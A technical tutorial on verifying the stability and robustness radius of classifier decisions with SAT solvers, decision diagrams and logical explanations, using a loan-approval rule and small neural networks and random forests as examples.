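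A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. With a limit of 30 minutes per image, the program proved 641 of 740 decisions robust to changes in any five pixels, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. Successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones. Allowing a sixth pixel to change reduced the success rate from 87% to 57%. The networks are small by current standards, and the largest has 34,688 neurons. Deng and colleagues tested that network only with changes to three pixels. The program proved the decisions for eight images robust, taking 13 minutes per image on average.

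Deng and colleagues computed these success rates after removing every image for which they already knew a successful attack, so the rates don't give the share of all decisions that are robust. One network classified all 100 digits correctly. Known attacks that changed at most five pixels succeeded on 43 of them, and the verifier proved 52 of the others robust and left 5 undecided. Between 52 and 57 of the 100 decisions are therefore robust to changes of at most five pixels.

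### How these tests go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to treat a sample as a proof. If an image has 256 yes/no pixels and exactly one of them is critical, a test of 100 randomly chosen flips will miss it 61% of the time. If only one of the 32,640 pairs of pixels changes the decision, 1,000 random attempts have a 3% chance of finding it. A failed attack, however clever, also checks only a sample. A claim makes this mistake when it covers more instances than were evaluated and no proof covers the rest.

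The model encoded for the solver may differ from the deployed program, which might scale inputs or break ties differently, or might have changed since the tester wrote the encoding. If a counterexample doesn't change the deployed program's decision, the two disagree. An "unsatisfiable" answer provides no counterexample to check, so it is worth comparing the encoding with the deployed program on the instance itself, its neighbours and a few thousand random instances before running the solver.

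If a faulty encoding contains a contradiction, the formula never has a solution and every decision looks stable. To detect this, the tester can remove the condition that the decision must differ and check that the original instance is then a solution. The tester can also query a decision known to be unstable, such as Alice's, and check that the formula has a solution.

The solver can also contain errors. Yang and colleagues found a bug in their program, which sometimes drew false conclusions about a neuron whose output was 0. The bug would have been hard to find by ordinary testing, but the proof checker rejected the faulty reasoning. They add that tools in the annual competitions for neural network verification have repeatedly given wrong answers. If the proof has been checked, users don't need to trust the solver, but they still need to check the encoding.

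Rounding can change the classifier too. To make a neuron easier to analyse, Shi and colleagues multiply its weights by a constant and drop the remaining decimals. If we drop the decimals in the earlier example without multiplying first, 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52 becomes A − C ≥ 0. The instance 100 now looks stable, but in the original neuron flipping either A or C reverses its acceptance. Multiplying by 10 first gives 11A + 9B − 10C ≥ 5, which matches the original neuron's decisions on all eight instances.

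Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the rounding is harmless. When Shi and colleagues trained single neurons to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, one digit of precision gave about 97.8% accuracy and two digits gave 98.6%, but these similar figures don't show that the decisions one flip away were the same. The solver and the deployed program can also disagree if the solver uses exact arithmetic and the program uses rounded decimals. This is more likely when a score is extremely close to the threshold, so the tester should run those instances on the deployed program.

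When a solver runs out of time on a query, it hasn't shown whether the decision is robust. A report that divides all decisions into "robust" and "not robust" may have put the unfinished ones in either group. Deng and colleagues found that the undecided cases can also vary between runs, because their program plans its work using measured times, which fluctuate. When k is 1 and the features have few values, the n + 1 evaluations will settle an undecided case. For larger distances, the tester can only extend the time limit or report the case as undecided.

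## Testing a decision in a decision diagram

A SAT solver starts over with every query. A tester with thousands of decisions to check may do better to rewrite the classifier once, in a form that makes each check easy. Researchers call this *knowledge compilation*. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes it as transforming a logical constraint into a circuit, usually one of AND and OR gates. The resulting *compiled model* makes the same decision as the original on every instance. Compiling can take a long time or run out of memory, but afterwards a program can find an instance's robustness radius in time proportional to the compiled model's size.

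Compiling a classifier into a decision diagram is often not worthwhile if the tester only wants to check stability. Chan and Darwiche compiled one classifier with 36 features, nearly all of them yes/no, into a diagram with 59,905 nodes. Computing a radius means visiting up to 60,000 nodes, whereas following the instance and its neighbours through the diagram one at a time takes about 1,400 steps. The tester can also run the neighbours through the original classifier without compiling anything. A diagram becomes worthwhile when the tester wants the radius of many instances or has questions about the whole model.

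### The lender's rule as a diagram

An *ordered binary decision diagram* (OBDD) tests yes/no features in a fixed order. Each node tests one feature and has two outgoing edges, one for each answer. Every route ends at one of two *sinks*, labelled 1 and 0, or accept and reject here. For the lender's rule, in the order employed, male, owner, three nodes are enough:

| Node | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|
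| employed (start) | reject | go to male |
| male | go to owner | accept |
| owner | reject | accept |

Alice's path, for input 100, goes through the employed, male and owner nodes and ends at reject. The path for the applicant at 000 reaches reject after one test, because the other two features don't affect the decision for someone without a job. The address has no node. If a diagram has no redundant nodes, a feature that never affects the decision never appears in it, so a tester can identify irrelevant features by seeing which ones are missing.

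The order in which a diagram tests features affects its size. Testing male, then employed, then owner takes four nodes, because the diagram needs separate employment tests for men and for women. Testing male, then owner, then employed takes only three, because the route for men and the route for women who own property lead to the same employment test. Sharing nodes in this way can make a diagram far smaller than the table of all instances.

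### Computing the radius

To find the radius of an instance x, the program works from the sinks up to the start. It gives each node a value R, the smallest number of flips that would take x from that node to the opposite decision. The sink with the opposite decision has the value 0, since no more flips are necessary. The sink with x's own decision has the value ∞, since no flips can help once a route has ended there. At any other node, x can follow its own branch for free or take the other branch at the cost of one flip:

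R(node) = min( R(own branch), 1 + R(other branch) )

The value at the start is the robustness radius. Alice and the applicant at 000 are both rejected, so accept has the value 0 and reject has the value ∞ in both calculations:

| Node | Alice (100) | Applicant 000 |
|---|---|---|
| owner | min(∞, 1 + 0) = 1 | min(∞, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| male | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 | min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| employed (start) | min(1, 1 + ∞) = 1 | min(∞, 1 + 1) = 2 |

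Alice's radius is 1 and the other applicant's is 2, as before. The two calculations differ only in the last row. Alice has a job, so her own branch leads to the male node, while the applicant at 000 needs one flip to reach it.

The method works because each route to the opposite sink requires certain values only for the features it tests. To make x follow a route, we need to flip only the tested features whose values in x differ from the required ones.

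Shi and colleagues credit the method to *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* and give the formula in a footnote, with 0 for the reject sink and ∞ for the accept sink. These values are correct only for accepted instances. A program that uses them for all instances returns 0 for every rejected one, so a tester should try the program on at least one rejected instance.

The program computes each node's value once, from two values it already has, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes. It has to store these values because following every route separately could take far longer. For example, a diagram that determines whether the number of 1s among 256 features is odd has 511 nodes but 2²⁵⁶ routes.

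To find which features to flip, the program also records which branch gave the smaller value at each node. It then follows the recorded branches down from the start and flips a feature whenever the branch doesn't match the instance's value for that feature. For 000, it first flips employment. The two branches tie at the male node, so there are two nearest acceptances, 110, which also flips sex, and 101, which flips ownership instead. Following all the ties finds every nearest instance with the opposite decision. When the radius is 1, the sensitivity equals the number of routes with the fewest flips, because each critical feature gives exactly one such route, and Alice has two. Ji and Darwiche give an algorithm for random forests that returns the features along with the radius, though it works on a circuit that represents the reasons for the decision.

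### More values, more classes and fewer permitted changes

Chan and Darwiche's diagrams can have more than two edges per node, one for each value of a feature. The only change to the method is that taking any branch other than x's adds 1 to the value. If there are more than two classes, the diagram has a sink for each class, and every sink except the one for x's class has the value 0.

When only one other class matters, the tester gives the value 0 to that class's sink alone. In the earlier outing example, a friend who likes reading goes to the beach on a hot day, and the tester wants the smallest number of changes that leads to the mountain. If the diagram tests temperature first, one path to the mountain requires changing hot to mild and then reading to climbing. Another requires changing hot to freezing and then reading to skiing. Each path requires two changes and none requires fewer,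 so the radius with respect to the mountain is 2.

The costs can differ from 1. If a temperature may move only one step at a time, going from hot to freezing should cost 2. If an applicant can't change a feature, every branch for that feature except the applicant's own should cost ∞. A quick test for bias assigns a cost of 1 to changes in protected features and ∞ to changes in all others. The result is finite exactly when changing only protected features can reverse the decision. With sex as the only protected feature, the result is 1 for Alice and ∞ for the applicant at 000. With several protected features, one pass through the diagram covers all their combinations, which a tester would otherwise have to try separately.

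The method also works on decision trees, which are diagrams whose branches never rejoin. A tree may test features in a different order on each branch, but this doesn't affect the formula, which only requires that no route test the same feature twice.

### Why a repeated test breaks the method

If a route tests a feature twice, the program can give the feature a different value each time. Suppose a diagram accepts applicants without a job and sends everyone else to a second employment test, which accepts on yes and rejects on no. Nobody can reach the rejection, so the classifier accepts everyone and the radius is infinite. For an employed applicant, however, the program follows yes at the first test, counting no flips, then follows no at the second, counting one flip, and returns 1.

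The program can also overestimate the number of flips needed to change a decision, which is more dangerous because an unstable decision then looks stable. Suppose a diagram tests employment twice. The first test rejects on no and leads to the second on yes, and the second accepts on yes and rejects on no. An unemployed applicant would be accepted after one flip, but the program counts that flip at both tests and returns 2.

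A better formula won't fix this for all diagrams, because a fast method for finding the radius in every diagram would also solve every SAT problem quickly. For any list of clauses that a SAT solver takes as input, a small diagram can test the features of each clause in turn, reject as soon as a clause fails, and accept if none does, though it may test the same feature for many clauses. For an instance this diagram rejects, the radius is finite exactly when some other instance satisfies all the clauses.

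Decision trees with numeric features often test the same feature more than once, such as comparing age with 40 and then with 18. A tree has only one path to each leaf, so the program can treat each path separately. It combines all the comparisons of age on a path into one interval and adds 1 to the path's total if the patient's age lies outside it. It ignores any path with an empty interval. A diagram with shared nodes may have too many paths for this, and the remedy is to make the age bands the values of a single feature and test it once.

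### Compiling a linear classifier

Chan and Darwiche designed their compiler for naive Bayes classifiers, but Shi and colleagues note that it works for any linear classifier, including a single neuron with yes/no inputs and outputs. Once some features have been tested, they affect the decision only through the running total of their weights, so paths with the same total at that point can share a node.

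The lender's rule accepts when 2 × employed + male + owner ≥ 3. After the employment test, the total is 0 or 2. If it is 0, the other two features can add at most 2, so the decision is reject. If it is 2, the compiler adds a node for male. After that test, the total is 2 or 3. A total of 3 is enough to accept, but if the total is 2, the decision depends on ownership. The result is the three-node diagram above.

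With decimal weights, two routes rarely have exactly the same total. The compiler therefore computes, for each node, the interval of totals that would lead to the same decisions on all the remaining features. It sends any route with a total in that interval to that node. The range of prior probabilities that left the pregnancy classifier unchanged comes from the interval at the starting node.

This limits the size of the diagram. After k of n yes/no features, there are at most 2ᵏ routes to distinguish and at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 ways to classify the remaining features, because each of their 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations switches from reject to accept at one running total. The smaller of these limits is largest when k is about n/2, so the number of nodes grows at most in proportion to 2^(n/2) instead of 2ⁿ. Chan and Darwiche estimated that this made classifiers with up to 50 features practical. For random classifiers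 with 30 features and about a billion instances, the diagrams had around 66,000 nodes with random feature orders and 50,000 when the compiler sorted the features by how much they could affect the result. A mushroom classifier with 22 features and about 10¹⁴ instances needed 43,638 nodes in the best order they found.

No general method is likely to be fast in every case. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) prove in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* that compiling a naive Bayes classifier exactly is NP-hard, and the same holds for a neuron with real-valued weights.

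The problem is easier when the weights are small whole numbers. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. Every running total that matters is then one of about 2W whole numbers, so the compiler needs at most about 2W nodes for each feature. Shi and colleagues give the compilation time and the diagram's size as proportional to nW. For the lender's rule, W is 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 7.

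The rounding described in the previous section turns decimal weights into whole numbers, but each extra digit multiplies W by about ten. That section's example neuron, 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52, has W = 35 with one decimal place and W = 367 with two. The simpler rule A + B − C ≥ 1 makes the same eight decisions with W = 4. So W measures the precision of the written weights, which may be much higher than the decisions require.

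In 2020, Shi and colleagues measured the effect of precision on single neurons trained to distinguish the digit 0 from the digit 1. The images had 256 black or white pixels, far too many for the exact compiler, whose worst case is on the order of 2¹²⁸ nodes. They trained ten neurons from different random starting points and compiled each at several levels of precision. The average accuracies mentioned earlier, about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two, come from this experiment. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, and at five all ten compilations ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of image digits showed a similar pattern.

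The experiment showed that compilers could handle neurons with hundreds of inputs instead of dozens if the weights were coarse. For computing the radius of a single neuron, the sorting shortcut is simpler and needs no rounding. The diagrams are useful as parts of a network and for counting instances.

### From neurons to a network

If every neuron outputs 0 or 1, connecting the neurons' diagrams in the same way as the neurons themselves gives a circuit that computes the network's decision. The radius formula doesn't work directly on this circuit because several neurons usually take the same pixel as input, which causes the same problem as repeated tests in a diagram.

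Shi and colleagues therefore rewrite the circuit as a *sentential decision diagram* (SDD). As *Proof Systems Based on Structured Circuits* (2026) explains, an SDD branches on several features at once and groups some of their combinations together. Each node divides its features into two sets, Y and Z. It lists cases that cover every combination of values for Y without overlapping, and gives each case its own rule about Z. A fixed tree, the *vtree*, determines how the features divide, much as the feature order does in an OBDD. For the lender's rule, Y could be male and owner, with two cases:

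- The applicant is male or owns property: accept if employed.
- The applicant is neither: reject.

Every OBDD is also an SDD, but an SDD can be exponentially smaller than the smallest OBDD for the same function.

The radius calculation also works on an SDD. To find the distance from a rejected instance to the nearest acceptance, the program adds, for each case, the fewest flips that make the case true and the fewest that satisfy its rule, then takes the smallest sum. No flip is counted twice, because Y and Z have no features in common. Alice needs one flip for the first case and none for employment, which gives 1. The applicant at 000 needs one for each, which gives 2. The second case always rejects, so its sum is ∞. For an accepted instance, the program first negates the SDD, which takes time proportional to its size.

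The compiler builds the network's SDD gate by gate, starting from the inputs and combining the SDDs of each gate's inputs into a new one. Combining two SDDs of sizes s and t takes time at most proportional to s × t, but the results can keep growing, so a long series of gates may take exponential time.

One of the networks that Shi and colleagues compiled distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 with 98.74% accuracy. It applies a 3 by 3 filter to the image, then a 2 by 2 filter, and feeds the resulting 3 by 3 grid to a final neuron. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so the exact compiler could handle each one without rounding. The compiled SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges.

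The SDD also showed which flips a tester could skip. Many pixels along the right and bottom borders, and a block nearer the middle, never affect the network's decision, so they can't be critical in any image. Most of the others can push the decision in only one direction. If turning a pixel on can only change the decision from 0 to 1, then turning it on can't reverse the decision for an image already classified as 1.

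### Later compilers

Shih and colleagues extended compilation to tree-shaped Bayesian networks with hidden variables between the class and the features. The size limit is worse for these networks, with an exponent of 3n/4 instead of n/2. For networks with more than two classes, *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier compiler that also merges equivalent partial classifiers. It also presents a newer method that produces a separate formula for each class, in a type of circuit suited to computing the reasons for a decision.

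*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compiles binarized neural networks into decision diagrams. It translates each block of the network into conditions on how many of its inputs are 1, which the diagrams can represent compactly. According to *QVIP* (2022), an earlier approach that learned the diagram from the network's behaviour had limited scalability, and diagram methods can hardly be extended to networks whose values take several bits each, because the space of possibilities is too large.

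Compilation therefore remains a method for small or specially structured models. The digit network above has 59 neurons if each position of a filter counts as one, whereas the exact verifier of Deng and colleagues proved some decisions robust on a network with 34,688 neurons. Shi and colleagues describe SAT-based methods as inherently more scalable, and recommend compilation for questions that a SAT solver can't easily answer, such as how many instances have a given radius. Evaluation or a solver is a better choice for testing a few decisions of a large network.

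### Stating the question in a query language

A tester could state each question in a general language and let software work out how to answer it, instead of writing a separate program for each one. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) propose such a language in *EXPLAINER* for classifiers with yes/no features and two classes. It works with *partial instances*, in which some values may be missing. AllPos(y) means that the classifier accepts every completion of the partial instance y, and AllNeg(y) means that it rejects them all.

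Their list of ready-made queries includes "minimum change required", which asks for a nearest instance with the opposite decision and so gives the radius. It has no query for stability, but the language can express one:

> x is stable if, for every y obtained from x by deleting one value, AllPos(y) or AllNeg(y) is true.

Deleting one value from x leaves two completions, x itself and one neighbour, so the condition requires every neighbour to get the same decision as x. For 000, the lender rejects both completions whichever value is deleted. For Alice, deleting "male" leaves one completion that the lender rejects and one that it accepts, so the condition fails.

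Arenas and colleagues prove that software can answer any fixed query in the language with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, provided that it can check AllPos and AllNeg quickly, as it can on decision trees, OBDDs and SDDs. The stability query doesn't need the solver, because there are only n partial instances to check. Their general method is guaranteed to find a nearest instance with a polynomial number of solver calls, while the formula above needs one pass through an OBDD. A language like this makes it easier to state exactly what someone tested, but a dedicated program may be much faster.

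### What a reviewer should check

As with a SAT encoding, the most important check is whether the compiled model matches the deployed one. A reviewer can settle a claim of stability by running the deployed classifier on the instance and its neighbours, but a claim that the radius is 5 relies on a correct compilation.

If two compiled versions of a model use the same feature order, a program can test their equivalence in time proportional to the sum of the diagrams' sizes. Chan and Darwiche suggest using this test to check whether rounding has changed any decision. However, the test requires a diagram of the unrounded model, and rounding is often necessary because that diagram would be too large. Comparing a model rounded to two digits with one rounded to three is possible more often, but agreement between them doesn't prove that either matches the original.

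For a single neuron, a reviewer can bound the effect of truncating the weights. If the compiler drops everything after the second decimal place, each weight changes by less than 0.01. With 256 weights and a threshold, the comparison shifts by less than 2.57, so any instance whose score is at least that far from the threshold keeps its decision. The reviewer can also compare the radii from the diagram with those from sorting the original weights. In a network, a changed output from one neuron can affect the next layer, so the bound for one neuron doesn't extend to the final decision.

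The feature order doesn't affect the radius, but it can determine whether compilation succeeds. For naive Bayes classifiers, Chan and Darwiche found that the worst order they tried gave diagrams at most about twice as large as the best. The difference can be much larger for other classifiers. Suppose a lender has records of twenty loans for each applicant and accepts anyone with at least one loan that is both closed and repaid on time. If the diagram tests the two features of each loan together, it needs 40 nodes. If it tests all twenty "closed" features before any "on time" feature, it needs 2,097,150, because it must keep every combination of closed loans separate. A report that a model was too large to compile should therefore name the orders the tester tried.

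The report should also give the size of the diagram and explain how the tester counted it, since some programs count nodes and others count edges. A model's architecture is a poor guide to the size of its diagram. Shi and colleagues trained two networks with the same architecture to distinguish 1 from 2, starting from different random values. Their accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%, but one SDD had 1,298 nodes and the other had 203. A retrained network may therefore be harder to compile than the previous version, and the tester has to compile the new version in any case before relying on the old results.

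## Reading stability off the reasons for a decision

Some programs explain a decision by listing the features responsible for it. If the list follows an exact definition, a tester can use it to determine whether the decision is stable, which features are critical and how large the robustness radius is.

A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a minimal set of the instance's feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are. "Minimal" means that dropping any value from the set would lose the guarantee. A *necessary reason* is a minimal set of features that can alter the decision if all of them change suitably. Many papers call these abductive and contrastive explanations. Two of the rejected loan applicants have the following reasons:

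| Instance | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Alice) | {not male, not owner} | {male}, {owner} |
| 000 | {not employed}, {not male, not owner} | {employed, male}, {employed, owner} |

The lender rejects every woman who rents, employed or not, so Alice's sex and lack of property together are enough to get her rejected. Changing either one gets her accepted. For the applicant at 000, having no job is enough for a rejection, and so is being a woman who rents. She would be accepted only if she had a job and either owned property or were a man.

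### How the two kinds of reason determine each other

Suppose we hold a set X of features fixed and let the rest vary. The decision can change exactly when the free features include a whole necessary reason. So X fixes the decision exactly when it contains at least one feature from every necessary reason. The sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that do this, known as the *minimal hitting sets* of the necessary reasons. By the same argument, the necessary reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons. For 000, a set that contains a feature from each of {employed, male} and {employed, owner} must contain either employment or both of the other features, which gives the two sufficient reasons in the table.

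*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality from an older result about lists of conditions that contradict each other. Here, the list consists of a SAT query that requires a different decision and one condition per feature that keeps its value. These conditions contradict each other because the classifier can't give one instance two decisions. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of kept values that still produces the contradiction, and a necessary reason is a minimal set of values whose release removes it. The MaxSAT query described earlier releases as few values as possible, so it finds a smallest necessary reason.

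### Critical features lie in every sufficient reason

A feature is critical exactly when it forms a necessary reason by itself. By the duality, this happens exactly when the feature belongs to every sufficient reason. An instance is therefore stable exactly when no feature belongs to all its sufficient reasons. Alice has only one sufficient reason, so both features in it are critical. The two sufficient reasons for 000 have no feature in common, so that rejection is stable.

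*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) proves the result without using necessary reasons. If some sufficient reason omits a feature t, then fixing every feature except t also fixes the decision. Conversely, if fixing every feature except t fixes the decision, dropping features from that set until it is minimal gives a sufficient reason without t. A program can therefore decide with one check, without listing any reasons, whether t is in every sufficient reason. For a yes/no feature, this check is the flip test.

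One of their examples shows that a decision can be stable even when every two of its sufficient reasons share a feature. A classifier reads four features and accepts if at least two of the first three are 1. At 1111 the sufficient reasons are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Any two of these share a feature, but no feature is in all three, so the acceptance is stable. Having two sufficient reasons with no feature in common is therefore enough to prove that a decision is stable, but not necessary.

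A tester with only one sufficient reason can still limit testing to the features in it, because it must contain every critical feature. If a program returns {not employed} for 000, employment is the only feature left to test. Flipping it gives Alice's instance, which the lender also rejects, so one evaluation shows that the decision is stable. According to *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023), finding one sufficient reason from an OBDD or a decision tree is easy, but listing them all is hard.

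In the same example, "The lender rejected her because she has no job" is a correct sufficient reason for 000, but people could easily make the mistake of inferring that the lender would accept her if she had one.

The word "necessary" can also mislead. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) describes earlier work that calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every sufficient reason, so a necessary feature in this sense is critical. But a feature that appears in a necessary reason may not be critical. For example, all three features appear in the necessary reasons for 000, and none is critical. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the features in at least one necessary reason are exactly those in at least one sufficient reason. Finding these features can be much harder than finding the critical ones. Huang and colleagues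 prove that it is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the class, even though checking whether a feature is critical takes polynomial time for them.

### The radius is the size of the smallest necessary reason

The features on which x differs from a nearest instance with a different decision form a necessary reason. Changing only a proper subset of them cannot alter the decision, since the result would be a nearer instance with a different decision. Conversely, every necessary reason can be changed in a way that alters the decision. The robustness radius is therefore the size of the smallest necessary reason, which is 1 for Alice and 2 for 000.

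By this duality, the radius is the size of the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every sufficient reason. Finding k sufficient reasons, no two of which share a feature, therefore proves that the radius is at least k. A reviewer can check this lower bound one reason at a time.

To find the radius itself, it is usually better to work with necessary reasons. A decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, but *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that, for a decision tree with yes/no features, all the necessary reasons can be found in polynomial time. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) adds that there are never more of them than the tree has leaves with a different class.

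### The complete reason and a rule for the radius

Joining all the sufficient reasons with OR gives the *complete reason* for a decision, a notion from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). For 000 it is

NOT employed OR (NOT male AND NOT owner)

and for Alice it is NOT male AND NOT owner. A feature is critical exactly when the complete reason implies the instance's value for it, as Alice's does for both sex and ownership. An instance can make the complete reason false and still get the same decision. For example, an unemployed man who rents does not satisfy Alice's complete reason, but the lender rejects him anyway, for lack of a job. With yes/no features, though, any minimal set of changes that makes the complete reason false does alter the decision, and these sets are the necessary reasons.

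Ji and Darwiche, in their 2026 paper on random forests, compute the radius from the complete reason with three rules:

- A single feature value counts 1.
- AND takes the smallest of its parts' numbers.
- OR adds its parts' numbers.

The result is the smallest number of values that must change to make the formula false. An AND is false as soon as one part is, so we take the minimum over its parts, while an OR is false only when all its parts are, so we add their values. For 000, the part in brackets gets min(1, 1) = 1, and the OR gives 1 + 1 = 2. Alice's complete reason gives min(1, 1) = 1. A formula that is always true gets ∞, which covers constant classifiers. On the complete reason of an OBDD, the rules are equivalent to the recurrence in the previous section, and the program can find the features to change in the same way.

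The rules are correct only if the formula has two properties, which Darwiche and Ji identified in 2022. It must be *monotone*, meaning that each feature appears only with the value it has in the instance. It must also be *or-decomposable*, meaning that parts joined by OR share no features, though parts joined by AND may.

An example from Darwiche and Ji shows how much these conditions matter. A program admits an applicant to a course if all of the following hold:

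- exam passed OR good grades
- exam passed OR rich hometown
- exam passed OR work experience
- first-time applicant OR rich hometown
- NOT first-time applicant OR good grades OR work experience

The program admits Luna, who has passed the exam and has good grades, work experience and a rich hometown, but has applied before. Flipping her hometown alone reverses the decision. Applying the rules directly to this list makes her admission look stable, because the shortest lines count 2. But the list isn't monotone for Luna, because "first-time applicant" is already false for her. Removing that condition leaves "rich hometown" on its own in the fourth line, which then counts 1.

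Luna has four sufficient reasons, and each includes her hometown:

- exam, grades, hometown
- exam, hometown, work experience
- exam, not a first-time applicant, hometown
- grades, hometown, work experience

Joining these four with OR correctly expresses the complete reason, but the rules then give 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 because they count the shared hometown four times. Both errors make an unstable decision look stable. A reviewer should therefore check both whether a program used the complete reason and what form it was written in.

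### Reasons for features with more than two values

When a feature has several values, a necessary reason guarantees only that *some* change to its features alters the decision. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, give the example of a classifier that judges a patient, Susan, susceptible to a disease. She is at least 55, is overweight and has blood type A. One necessary reason for the decision is her age, and the other is her weight and blood type together. With two other weight classes and three other blood types, there are six ways to change both features. Only three of these reverse the decision: normal weight with type O, normal weight with type AB, and underweight with type O.

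The result about critical features still holds, as long as "critical" means that at least one change alters the decision. Someone who wants to know *which* change works needs more information. The stricter condition described earlier would supply it, because it requires every change to work. But in the outing example, no set of features meets that condition on the freezing day with the friend who likes reading. Amgoud and Cooper prove that a method cannot always give an answer if it mentions only the instance's own values and guarantees that every change works.

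A *general* reason can use any statement that is true of the instance, such as "the blood type is A, B or AB", rather than only the instance's own values. A general necessary reason consists of one or more such statements joined by OR, and making it false by changing all the features it mentions always changes the decision. For the friend who likes reading, one is "the temperature is freezing or mild". It is false only on a hot day, and then the decision is the beach. Another is "the activity is reading or climbing". It is false only if the activity is skiing, and then the decision is the mountain.

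Ji and Darwiche also describe a different classifier that gives Susan the same decision for the same ordinary reasons. But its general reasons differ, showing that changing her weight and blood type reverses the decision only if she becomes underweight with type B or AB. So no change to those two features reverses both classifiers' decisions, even though their necessary reasons are identical. Ji and Darwiche prove in the 2026 paper that the smallest necessary reasons and the smallest general ones always involve the same sets of features, so a tester who needs only the radius can use the complete reason.

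### Compiling random forests

To apply these methods to a random forest, a program must first turn the trees' vote into a formula. Ji and Darwiche do this with a *sorting network*, a fixed series of comparisons that sorts any list of a given length. Each comparison takes two values and puts the larger one first. If the values are votes of 1 and 0, the larger is their OR and the smaller is their AND, so the whole network consists of OR and AND gates. Sorting moves all the 1s to the front, so the output in position k is 1 exactly when at least k trees vote yes. For three trees with votes a, b and c, the second output is

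(a AND b) OR ((a OR b) AND c)

which is 1 when at least two of them vote yes. Replacing a, b and c with formulas for when each tree votes yes gives a circuit for the forest. If there are more than two classes, the program compares a class with each rival by sorting the votes for the class together with the negated votes for the rival.

This step is fast, taking at most 324 seconds on each of 19 datasets even with 1,000 trees. But the trees usually test the same features, so parts joined by OR overlap, and the adding rule would give wrong answers. Ji and Darwiche therefore convert the circuits into decision graphs in which a path may test a feature again only to divide the values still possible at that point. They can then extract a complete reason of the right form in time proportional to the size of the graphs.

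The conversion takes the most computation. The table gives results for seven of the datasets. Compiled sizes and times are averaged over the classes, and the radius is averaged over up to 100 test instances.

| Dataset | Trees | Nodes in forest | Compiled nodes per class | Seconds per class | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 100 | 1,084 | 119 | 3.9 | 1.00 |
| banknote | 100 | 1,996 | 1,783 | 14.4 | 1.00 |
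| ann-thyroid | 100 | 2,092 | 293,176 | 2,227.6 | 1.25 |
| wine-recog | 25 | 403 | 2,560,011 | 3,154.9 | 1.41 |
| ionosphere | 16 | 270 | 581,795 | 454.7 | 1.73 |
| appendicitis | 100 | 1,292 | 310,011 | 2,056.3 | 1.88 |
| mofn-3-7-10 | 100 | 2,904 | 22 | 0.5 | 1.90 |

These include the fastest and slowest compilations of the 19, which took half a second and almost 53 minutes per class. The size of a forest is a poor guide to how hard it is to compile. The largest forest in the table compiled to 22 nodes, while one with 403 nodes compiled to more than 2.5 million. After compilation, finding all the necessary reasons for a decision averaged less than 3 seconds on every dataset.

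Compilation is a lot of work for a stability test alone. The wine dataset had 27 test instances and the 25 trees contain at most 189 threshold tests, so about 5,100 evaluations of the forest would have been enough to determine which of the 27 decisions were stable. Compilation is more useful for someone who also wants the radii of the stable decisions, or the reasons themselves.

### What an average radius below 2 means

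The average radius ranged from 1.00 to 1.90 over the 19 datasets, and Ji and Darwiche call this robustness very low. No radius is below 1, so an average of 1.25, for example, means that at most 25% of the tested decisions were stable. On iris, banknote and ecoli, the average was 1.00, so every tested decision was unstable. In 15 of the 19 datasets, at least half of the tested decisions were unstable.

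Whether this is a weakness depends on how far the features can move. Ji and Darwiche use the "any other value" rule, so a measurement can change from one end of its range to the other. Darwiche's 2023 tutorial contains a decision whose general reason is roughly that the patient is over 18 with a body mass index over 27, or over 40 with an index over 25. The patient is over 40 with an index over 27, so the decision stays the same if only the age falls to 30 or only the index falls to 26. It changes if the recorded age drops below 18 or the index drops below 25, so the radius is 1, though few people would call the classifier fragile for treating a child differently.

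A radius of 1 everywhere can indicate that one feature is very informative. In the outing example, the decision is to go to the beach exactly when the day is hot, so changing the temperature can alter any of the nine decisions, and their average radius is 1.00. A low average is more worrying if the features are answers that a clerk could easily enter wrongly or an applicant could invent. For measurements with small errors, the averages in this study provide little evidence either way, and a tester would have to repeat the test with changes limited to nearby intervals.

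### Counterfactuals that cover a region

A necessary reason together with suitable new values identifies one instance with a different decision. This proves that the decision is unstable, but it may be poor advice for an applicant, whose other circumstances may change too. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) proposes *conjunctive counterfactuals*, which guarantee a different decision for a set of instances. Each specifies which features to change and to what values, and which features to keep as they are. The remaining features can take any value.

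To construct one, a program takes three steps:

1. Find a necessary reason and an instance y that differs from x only in those features and gets a different decision.
2. Find a sufficient reason for the decision on y that includes all the changed features.
3. Keep the other features in that sufficient reason fixed, and leave everything else free.

For Alice, the program might change ownership, which gives the accepted instance 101. A sufficient reason for that acceptance is {employed, owner}. Ownership is the feature being changed, so employment is the feature to keep, and sex can take either value. The resulting advice is that if Alice buys property and keeps her job, the lender will accept her whatever is recorded as her sex. The flip test shows only that the lender will accept her if she buys property and nothing else changes.

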